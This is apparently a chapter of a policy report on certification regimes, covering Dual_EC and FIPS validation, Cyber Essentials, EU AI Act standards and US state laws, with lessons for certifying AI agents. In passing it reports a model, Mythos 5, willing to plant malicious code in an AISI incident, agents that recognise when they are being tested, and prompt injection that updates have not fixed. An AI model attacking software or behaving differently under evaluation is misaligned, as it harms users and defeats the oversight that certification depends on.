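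### Why validated products used the supplied constants

Instead of trusting Q, implementers could generate their own constants under an appendix to the standard, provided they did so verifiably at random. In principle, a cautious vendor could have used Dual_EC safely.

Validation removed most of that freedom. The official tests compared a module's outputs with known answers that depended on the constants in the appendix. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project wrote in December 2013 that the project had asked about this and learned that a module using Dual_EC had to use those constants to get a FIPS 140-2 certificate. A vendor that replaced the suspect constants with safe ones could therefore follow the standard but not get its Dual_EC implementation certified.

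OpenSSL had included Dual_EC at the request of a paying customer, although its developers knew about the generator's reputation. Marquess explained that validations were so slow and expensive that it made sense to put as much as possible into each one. OpenSSL's version later turned out to have a bug that made it fail whenever a program tried to use it, but the module had passed all the official tests. The fix was tiny, but the developers decided against it because changing a validated module cost too much and evidently nobody had been using the generator.

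The version rule made it harder for other vendors to remove Dual_EC, which NIST now advised against, because they had to consider revalidation before disabling it. In October 2013, Minnoch (2013) offered to help customers of the InfoGard laboratory find out whether a new version could disable the generator "without going through a lengthy revalidation effort".

A research team led by Stephen Checkoway later measured how practical the attack was. The team replaced the constants in several products with its own and attacked the products' encrypted connections. In the easiest case, one of RSA's libraries, the team recovered the generator's state in seconds.

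Dual_EC could also be unsafe with other constants. Firewalls from Juniper Networks ran it with Juniper's own constant and were meant to pass the result through a second generator, but a bug skipped that step. In 2012 intruders replaced the constant in Juniper's code with their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not discover this until December 2015. The documents accompanying the firewalls' FIPS certificates listed only the second generator.

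### What the reviewers found and what NIST changed

NIST asked its main advisory committee to review what had gone wrong, and the committee appointed seven outside experts. They included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, and the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. Their July 2014 report found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and had not followed up the warnings it received. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, keep a fuller public record of comments and decisions, and use open competitions where possible. They said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

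NIST had already begun rewriting its procedures. In a revised draft, it invited outsiders to comment on whether the process had enough "inclusivity, transparency and balance". The final version, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016), set out principles for developing standards in the open, though NIST still has to consult the NSA. NIST now also reviews its old cryptographic standards regularly.

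The best sign that the reforms worked is how NIST chose its cryptographic methods to resist quantum computers. It opened a public competition in 2016, and researchers around the world spent years attacking the entries. In 2022 they broke two prominent candidates, Rainbow and SIKE. NIST published the first standards in August 2024. Eight years is slow, but researchers found these faults before NIST had standardised either candidate, whereas Dual_EC's critics had to argue against a published standard.

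These reforms changed how NIST writes its cryptographic standards, and NIST can draw on them in its newer work on AI agents. They did little to change validation. In 2012, a laboratory could follow every rule and still certify a module that used Dual_EC, because its job was to test whether the module implemented the generator correctly, not to judge whether the generator was trustworthy.

### When the evaluator does not bear the loss

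In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, security researchers with ties to Cambridge University, examined why government-style evaluation so often disappoints. The paper goes back to the Ware Report, which a committee chaired by Willis Ware wrote for the US Department of Defense in 1970. Much of modern security certification descends from that report. The committee had in mind a military that would evaluate computers and then use them for its own secrets, so careless evaluation would harm the evaluators' own side.

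Commercial certification kept the method but lost this incentive. The vendor now pays the laboratory, the bank or agency buys the product, and somebody else may bear the loss. Murdoch and Anderson had seen the result in 2008, when they and Saar Drimer showed that a criminal could use simple tools to tap two widely used models of British card payment terminal and record customers' card details and PINs. Both models had passed an evaluation, but the reports were secret, so neither customers nor researchers could find out what the evaluators had missed.

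Certification needs either an evaluator who suffers from its own mistakes or enough openness for others to find them. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson judged that both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria fell short, and 11 years later Janovsky and colleagues found that the lack of transparency was still a problem. Laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the tests. According to NIST, when an outsider reports that a validated module breaks the rules, a testing laboratory first judges whether the complaint has merit, though the CMVP then reviews it and can investigate the laboratory's methods.

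Dual_EC complicates the argument a little, because an evaluator's stake in the result does not help if a more powerful part of the same organisation wants the flaw. The US government was evaluating products for its own use, much as Ware had imagined, and its agencies bore part of the risk. But the NSA presumably expected to be the only one with the secret needed to exploit the weakness, so it had less to fear than anyone else.

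### What validation catches

Defenders of the programme have good evidence that it finds mistakes. In the early 2000s NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules tested (49%). In 158 modules they found errors in the documentation or in how the vendor had interpreted the standard. Of 332 tests of individual algorithms, 88 (27%) revealed a security flaw. NIST had an interest in publishing these figures, and some of the flaws may have been minor. Still, without the tests, vendors would have sold many of those products with the flaws in them.

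Buyers could hardly have found these errors themselves. Badly encrypted data looks just like well encrypted data, and a salesman can make either sound impressive. Even 808bits, a critic of the programme, credits it with driving out a generation of worthless products and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for procurement.

Hurst, another critic, sees value in the discipline that validated hardware imposes. A hardware security module is a device that uses keys without releasing them, which makes a key much harder to lose the way Microsoft lost one to the attackers known as Storm-0558. They obtained a signing key that had left its isolated environment and used it to break into customers' email.

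Certification tests can themselves introduce security flaws. In 2019 Yubico found that some of its FIPS-certified security keys produced weaker random numbers just after being plugged in. The self-tests required for certification had left predictable data in memory, and the keys then used some of it. The consumer model, which skipped those tests, did not have the flaw.

Hesse suggests keeping the tests and changing what happens after them. NIST could rerun its existing automated algorithm tests after every fix. It could also publish how far each certified version has fallen behind, because its list doesn't distinguish a module that a vendor has patched 11 times from one that nobody has touched since 2019. Buyers could then ask how quickly a vendor delivers fixes, which the certificate now gives vendors a reason to delay.

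## Cyber Essentials, a short checklist that is revised regularly

In 2014 the British government launched Cyber Essentials, which certifies firms that take a few basic precautions, such as installing security updates and changing default passwords. Its first criteria also required firms to make administrators change their passwords regularly, for example every 60 days. The scheme dropped that rule in 2017, when PCI DSS still required a change every 90 days. The history of Cyber Essentials is the best case for writing simple criteria early, although the evidence that the scheme prevents attacks is weaker than the government suggests.

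### How the scheme works

In 2013 the UK government asked industry which security standard it should back, and concluded that none of the existing ones was suitable. CESG, the information security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then analysed successful attacks on a wide range of organisations. According to the summary of the government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2014), this analysis helped to identify the controls that best stop unskilled attackers who use widely available tools.

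Cyber Essentials has five controls. Firewalls block unwanted connections from the internet. Secure configuration means removing unused accounts and software and changing default passwords. Access control limits who can use each account, especially administrator accounts. Malware protection stops malicious programs from running, and patch management means installing security updates promptly.

For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, a senior executive signs it, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

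The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which replaced CESG, owns the criteria. IASME, a company that helped develop the scheme, has been its only delivery partner since April 2020. IASME had accredited more than 340 certification bodies by early 2024, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, the UK's technology department. Applicants pay their assessors, as with SOC 2, but the NCSC does not depend on certification fees the way AIUC does.

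Since October 2014, central government has required the certificate for contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. More than a third of the certificate holders that DSIT surveyed gave such contracts as their main reason for first certifying. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* counts 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025. In 2023 about 31% of large businesses held a certificate, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff did.

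### The argument for starting early

To write the checklist, the government only needed to know how unskilled attackers were getting in, and it had records of that. Waiting for a way to measure a firm's overall security would have left firms exposed to attacks that people already knew how to stop.

A longer standard would not necessarily have helped. Earlier researchers had found that medium-sized firms could not meet many of the requirements of ISO 27001. Even firms certified to ISO 27001 can miss the basics. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. One large company told the evaluators that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been monitoring.

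A short list should also be cheaper to correct, because assessors and firms have less to relearn.

### The Lancaster study

The government paid researchers at Lancaster University to test the controls. For *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 random entries from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They modelled the networks of four small firms on paper, including a web developer and a hotel business. For each vulnerability, they judged whether the controls would stop a remote attacker from exploiting it. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, later reported the results for the vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of the firms.

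| | Vulnerabilities | Fully mitigated | Partly mitigated | Not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 200 | 131 (65.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Relevant to at least one firm | 137 | 95 (69.3%) | 40 (29.2%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The researchers' 99% figure was for the four firms' networks, and it included vulnerabilities that were only partly mitigated. In nearly all of those cases, the firm remained exposed until the software's maker released a fix. DSIT misreports the figure as the share of the 200 vulnerabilities that the controls mitigated.

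Patching helped with 87.5% of the vulnerabilities, far more than any other control. This is slightly circular, since the catalogue lists known software flaws, which are usually fixed by updates. The researchers assumed that firms applied the controls almost perfectly. They compared the results with networks that had no controls, although three of the four firms already had automatic updates switched on. They also left out phishing, one of the two kinds of attack that the government had designed the scheme to stop.

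The study is good evidence that a firm that follows the checklist closes most of the known vulnerabilities in its software, but it does not show that certified firms follow the checklist.

### Surveys, insurance claims and selection

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that the controls work. The evaluators did not try to count the attacks the scheme had prevented.

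They also asked holders how fully they would have adopted each control without the certificate. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of ten. DSIT suspects that firms overestimated this, and it may be right, but the answers also suggest that many firms were already careful. If careful firms are more likely to get certified, certified firms will look safer even if the certificate does nothing. The TRUSTe seal had the opposite selection effect, because less trustworthy websites were more likely to obtain it.

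The government relies heavily on insurance data to show that the scheme works. In data from 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. Anne W (2024), the NCSC official in charge of the scheme, gives a later figure of 92%, which she attributes to the provider of the insurance that comes with certification. The UK Government cited the 92% in its anniversary speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

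A lower claim rate among certified firms can't by itself show that the certificate works, because selection could produce much of the difference. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, 1.45% of certified firms and 7.3% of the others will claim. Selection alone would then make the claim rate 80% lower among certified firms.

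A gap of 92% is harder to explain this way. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often for carefulness alone to explain the gap. Unless the two groups also differ in size or trade, the certificate, or the work of getting it, probably prevents some claims. The published figures don't show how many. They may also miss some common losses, because the bundled policy pays at most £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*.

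The wealth management firm St. James's Place provides better evidence, because it began requiring Plus certification from its partner firms in 2023, so the certified firms were not just those that chose to certify. Its head of cyber security reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe what is apparently the same network as more than 2,800 businesses. The 80% figure is a simple before-and-after comparison by the company that imposed the rule, and other changes in those years may have contributed to the fall. The company could have settled the question by requiring a randomly chosen half of its partners to certify a year before the rest.

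*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Strathclyde, is more critical. It draws on a survey of large organisations, a review of every question and test in the scheme, and an interview with a former assessor. The thesis notes high-profile break-ins at certified organisations and concludes that neither level provides independent assurance. It recommends, among other things, that assessors ask to see a firm's password policy instead of accepting "yes" as an answer.

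### From occasional to yearly revisions

The government did not revise the scheme regularly at first. The thesis *Cyber Essentials Scheme History 2011-2023* (adotcoop, 2024) reports a rewrite in February 2017 and then apparently no change to the requirements until 2020. In those years up to five organisations ran the scheme, and their questionnaires had between 34 and 53 questions. Under the 2017 text, firms could no longer substitute alternative controls, but one organisation still invited firms to list them in its questionnaire. Moving to a single delivery partner ended these differences.

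Cyber Essentials was quick to drop password expiry. Dionach's *Changes to the Cyber Essentials Questionnaire* reports that CREST, another organisation running the scheme, removed its question on expiry in 2017 after the NCSC changed its advice. Firms could use the old questionnaire until 28 September. The current criteria, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), go further and tell firms not to enforce regular expiry or complexity rules.

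The NCSC was slower to deal with cloud services. It published a revision in November 2021 that took effect in January 2022. Slaughter and May's *Cyber Essentials update for 2022* calls it the biggest since the launch and links it to new threats and home working. According to Counter Terror Business' *Cyber Essentials, a minimum baseline for all businesses*, the revision brought online software and cloud platforms into scope for the first time. Yet all four firms in the Lancaster study already used outside email services in 2015. The Lancaster researchers thought cloud services were already in scope, so the original text was probably also unclear.

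IASME now describes the revisions as annual, but version 3.2 of the requirements, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2025), dates from April 2025, two years after version 3.1. For the latest revision, the NCSC and IASME drew on feedback, investigations of breaches and IASME's own audits. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) reports that in these audits, IASME caught a small number of firms cheating on the Plus test. When an assessor found missing software updates, the firms installed them only on the sampled devices and then passed the retest.

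This is checkbox compliance with a technical test. As a simple remedy, assessors now retest the original devices and test a new random sample. If a fifth of a large firm's devices still lack the updates, a new sample of ten will include at least one of them 89% of the time. A firm that fails a second time also loses its basic certificate.

Firms now fail automatically if they take more than 14 days after release to install critical or high-risk updates. They also fail if they don't use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on every cloud service that offers it. IASME announced the new requirements on 3 November 2025 and the changes to the Plus test on 12 February 2026. Both applied to new applications from 27 April, so firms had almost six months' notice of the requirements and about ten weeks' notice of the test changes.

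Firms that had already opened an application got another six months to certify under the old version. Since certificates last a year, none issued under the old criteria can remain valid for more than about 18 months after the change. Under FIPS 140-1, the equivalent period was almost 16 years.

### Why the five headings have lasted

The NCSC has renamed two of the original five headings, and has changed the criteria under all of them.

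| 2014 heading | 2026 heading | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary firewalls and internet gateways | Firewalls | Remote access to a firewall's settings needs multi-factor authentication or a list of approved addresses |
| Secure configuration | Secure configuration | Devices must lock or slow down after repeated wrong guesses |
| User access control | User access control | Multi-factor authentication is in, and regular password changes are out |
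| Malware protection | Malware protection | Firms can allow only approved programs instead of using antivirus software |
| Patch management | Security update management | The 14 days for serious flaws were an example and are now a limit |

Most of this stability looks like sound judgement. The headings cover tasks that still need doing, and the NCSC has replaced the methods under them. It has also deleted criteria, which AIUC had not done by July 2026. A government that owns the text and faces no vote from certificate holders can make such changes more easily than a committee.

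Backups are the most likely exception. The UK Government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2014) requirements deliberately left out controls for recovering from an attack. But ransomware, which encrypts a firm's files and demands payment, was already a known threat, and the launch announcement, UK Government's *New scheme to help businesses defend against cyber threats goes live* (2014), mentioned CryptoLocker, a well-known example. Twelve years later the NCSC "highly" recommends backups and has moved the advice nearer the front of the document, but still does not require them. An assessor could check for backups by asking a firm to restore a file. If the NCSC is avoiding a sixth heading only because everyone knows the scheme as "the five controls", that would be lock-in, though it may just want to keep the scheme cheap and focused on prevention.

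### What would carry over to AI agents

The first Cyber Essentials criteria aged well partly because they dealt with known attacks. People who certify agents have a shorter record to work from. They know about prompt injection and excessive permissions, but few firms have run agents for long, and the underlying models change several times a year.

The remedies for ordinary software and AI agents differ even more. In the Lancaster study, patching provided most of the protection because a vendor's fix usually closes a known security hole. No update has closed off prompt injection, because attackers can reword their hidden instructions. A new version of a model may also behave worse than the old one, so requiring firms to install it within 14 days could make their agents less safe.

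Checkable controls transfer better to AI agents. An assessor can confirm an agent's access limits, logging and handling of secrets much as they would confirm that a laptop is up to date. These criteria should remain useful when the model changes, because they apply to the software around it.

The third reason the scheme lasted was that the government made modest claims for it. In 2014 it said the scheme was no "silver bullet" and compared a certificate to an MoT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, which shows only that a car passed on the day of the test. Any certifier of AI agents could make equally modest claims, but it is hard to keep them modest. The UK Government's current page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, claims that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats", although its designers never meant it to stop targeted attacks.

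Agent certifiers will feel more pressure to overclaim, because buyers mainly want to know how an agent will behave, which a short checklist can't show. In the AISI incident, a block on outside connections would have kept Mythos 5's malicious code away from a real software project, but checking for that block would not have revealed that the model was willing to attack.

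## Laws that give standards legal effect

The British government requires Cyber Essentials certification for some contracts, and a firm that dislikes the criteria can decline to bid. The European Union's AI Act applies well beyond government contracts. It gives companies that follow certain standards a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat them as having met the law unless somebody shows otherwise. Several American states offer a smaller benefit, usually a defence in court for firms that follow a named framework.

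### How a European standard gets legal force

Most duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as a safety component in a machine. Many of these duties are broad. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate, and people must be able to oversee it. The details come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has legislated this way since 1985, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

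Article 40 of the Act contains the presumption, which covers only the requirements that a listed standard addresses. The authorities can still act against a system that follows every standard but endangers people. Providers may also comply with the law without following the standards, but they must then demonstrate themselves that they meet each requirement.

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do their own assessments, without an outside auditor. Providers of certain biometric systems can do the same only if they follow harmonised standards. A weak criterion would therefore do more damage here than in SOC 2, where an accountant must at least look at the firm's controls.

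CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee drafts the standards for the AI Act, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.

### Three years for the first standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

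In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up their work on standards. They can now publish a draft without a formal vote if it gets enough support at the enquiry stage, when national bodies and other interested parties comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the comments would have to wait for the next version. A first standard could therefore acquire legal force with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The measures also included a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

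The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. It went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. By then, almost three and a half years had passed since the Commission's request.

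The EU had meanwhile postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Its amending law of 8 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes part of the burden on companies to the late standards. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of these duties were due to start. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

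The Commission had wanted the compliance deadlines to depend on when standards were ready. The final law uses fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. This was probably the better choice, because companies with experts on the committee would otherwise have had a reason to work slowly. But fixed dates increase the temptation to publish a draft and revise it later.

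EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its listing. At that pace, the risk management standard would be listed around May 2027, seven months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems. Any draft that starts its enquiry after December 2026 would miss that deadline unless CEN and CENELEC skip the vote.

| Subject | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Listed, with legal effect |
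| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, with enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Assessing conformity | prEN 18285 | In development |

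The titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The date of the risk management draft comes from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The first AI criteria with a presumption of conformity concern how a company manages its work. The standard addresses the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Drafts that are still unfinished cover harder questions, such as how accurate or how resistant to attack a system must be.

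### What the standards mean for agents

None of the titles in Luxembourg's list mentions agents, and the Act has no separate category for them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, while one that writes code or books travel usually is not, even if it has far more permissions. The standards on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity should still apply to high-risk agents, and some may be stricter than private criteria. The Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, whereas AIUC-1 makes a control for pausing or stopping an agent optional.

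A European standard written for agents will probably have to wait. JTC 21 postponed new proposals outside the Commission's request until it had finished its enquiries, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Postponing them is sensible because the committee has missed two deadlines, but agent developers may spend several years adapting their records and audits to standards that JTC 21 planned before many firms used agents.

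The 2026 amendments could entrench these standards further. They call for the Commission to request additional material, based on the harmonised standards already listed, for industries that must follow both the AI Act and older product safety laws. This will save medical device makers, for example, from having to meet two conflicting sets of rules. But a poor definition or weak test in a first standard could spread to the standards for several industries.

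High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarified this grace period. How long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents would lose the exemption within months. Otherwise, an agent sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, even if its behaviour changed completely.

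The Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models that most agents run on. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these duties. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### How to challenge or replace a harmonised standard

A bad standard is easiest to stop before the Commission lists it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a substantive review of each finished standard against the Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials held a trial review of all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality management rule, because its idea of risk differed too much from the Act's.

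The Commission's checklist requires tests to be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. This is a good rule for most products, but for agents it could favour criteria on logs and access limits over criteria on behaviour, because behaviour is harder to test reproducibly.

Once the Commission has listed a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the listing. A researcher who finds a fault in a standard would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

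The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption. It told the Ombudsman it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This power gives the Commission some leverage over the committee, though to use it, officials would have to write the technical detail they have so far left to others.

Ordinary revisions go back through the standards bodies, and a new version gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it. The Commission listed EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If it lists later versions as quickly, a firm that adopts an improved text early will lack the presumption only briefly. A long review would recreate the problem with FIPS 140, where customers had to choose between newer code and certified code.

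The EU's Court of Justice provides some further control over harmonised standards. In 2016 it ruled in the James Elliott case that these standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies write them. In 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. People can therefore demand to read the finished standards, but the Court has not decided whether they may also see the minutes and drafts.

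### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The committee's list does not give employers, so the group established affiliations itself. A head count is only a rough measure of who influenced the text.

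The Commission replied with a survey, launched by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. On the campaigners' figures, about 79 members were corporate and 64 were not, so reclassifying just eight corporate members would reverse the majority. Independent consultants could easily account for that many, because one count may treat them as business and the other as independent. The survey may also have covered a different set of people.

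Neither figure is much evidence about capture. The Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states, gives the other usual defence, that comments on drafts should reflect a national consensus. A company therefore has to convince its national standards body first. But a multinational can send experts to several national bodies, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to even one.

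The EU tries to correct this by giving an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work of all kinds. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is further evidence against outright capture, because accepting the standard would have saved a lot of work for companies already certified to it.

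The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the public also has no access to the agendas and minutes.

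The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and credits the Commission with a meaningful review of the finished standards. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. If participants' employers, consultants' clients and the response to each comment were published, outsiders could see whose proposals got into the text. Without this information, campaigners can show that industry has a strong position on the committee, but not that it has used that position to weaken a criterion. In the case of Dual_EC, outsiders learned how much control the NSA had only from leaked documents.

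### American defences for following a framework

American states have mostly tied standards to liability after something goes wrong. Ohio was first, with its Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018. The Act does not require businesses to adopt a security framework, but if customers sue a business over a data breach and claim that its security was unreasonable, the business can defend itself by showing that it had a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised one. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 family and a set of controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. PCI DSS counts only in combination with another framework.

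Under Ohio's law, when a framework's owner publishes a final revision, a business has one year from the publication date to conform to it, or it can no longer rely on the defence. A related Connecticut law, passed in 2021, shields firms from punitive damages and allows six months.

A legal deadline for moving to a standard's new version is a good answer to one cause of lock-in, and it can be stricter than the standard's own deadline. Merchants had two years to move to version 4.0 of PCI DSS, but an Ohio merchant would have had to switch within one to keep its legal defence.

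But the one-year rule only speeds up revisions that the framework's owner decides to make. It would not have ended mandatory password expiry during the years when standards bodies left that requirement unchanged. It also doesn't help a better framework that is missing from the statute, because legislators have to add it. Few, if any, reported cases seem to have been decided on the Ohio defence, so its effect on firms' security is largely unknown.

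Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming or certain other methods. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework.

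The Texas law refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, so it stays current without a new vote. It gives no transition period, but the word "substantially" should protect a firm that is still catching up with a new version. NIST published the profile in July 2024 and wrote it mainly for systems that generate content, so a company whose agent has made unauthorised payments could rely on a framework that covers only part of the problem. The company must still have found the violation itself, so a policy that nobody uses should not be enough.

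Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Companies that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if they also followed NIST's AI risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. The new law concentrates on notices, explanations and human review, and appears to have dropped both the defence and the duty to manage risks.

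Legislators can later remove a framework that a statute names, as they evidently did in Colorado before any court could test it. Firms that had built a compliance programme around the state's original law probably got less for their money than they expected.

### Licensing private verifiers

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's Senate Bill 813 in 2025. As originally proposed, it would have had the attorney general license private organisations to set safety requirements and certify AI developers that met them. Certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee and did not become law.

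Supporters of the idea took it to other states, and in 2026 bills to license "independent verification organisations" appeared in states including Virginia and Ohio. No state seems to have a licensed verifier at work yet.

The idea draws on "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed.

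A verifier could change its tests in weeks without waiting for a committee or a legislature, which would make criteria much easier to revise. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A defence against injury claims would make a lenient certificate even more valuable to developers and reduce what injured people could recover.

The outcome depends on whether the state can tell an efficient verifier from a lax one. It could repeat some of the verifiers' tests and compare incidents among the agents each one certified. But serious accidents may be too rare to distinguish good verifiers from lucky ones, and repeating tests would help little with agents that recognise when they are being tested. Until researchers solve that problem, a state would be safer licensing verifiers for specific claims, such as limits on an agent's access,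 and leaving ordinary liability rules unchanged.

### When courts accept what firms invented

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a theory of how compliance practices turn into law without any legislator choosing them. Her main example was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers came up with written policies, grievance procedures and training. Other employers copied these practices, which came to look like compliance.

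Judges gradually adopted the same view. At first they mentioned an employer's policies, then they treated the policies as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and eventually some deferred to the policies without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to control. *Working Law*, her 2016 book, sets out the full argument.

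Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures over time, and were more likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power. This is good evidence that judges' reasoning changed, but weaker evidence that they decided cases wrongly, since some employers' procedures may have worked and most disputes never produce a written opinion.

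Other research suggests that some of these practices worked much better than others. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared records from 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making a person or committee responsible for diversity did more. A court that gave employers equal credit for both practices would have done little to discourage the less useful one.

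The EU's system fits the theory only partly. The AI Act specifies in advance which standards judges must accept, so they do not gradually come to accept industry's practices. The Commission reviews those standards first, and it has already refused one that many companies were using. A weak review would still produce much the same result that Edelman described, but faster.

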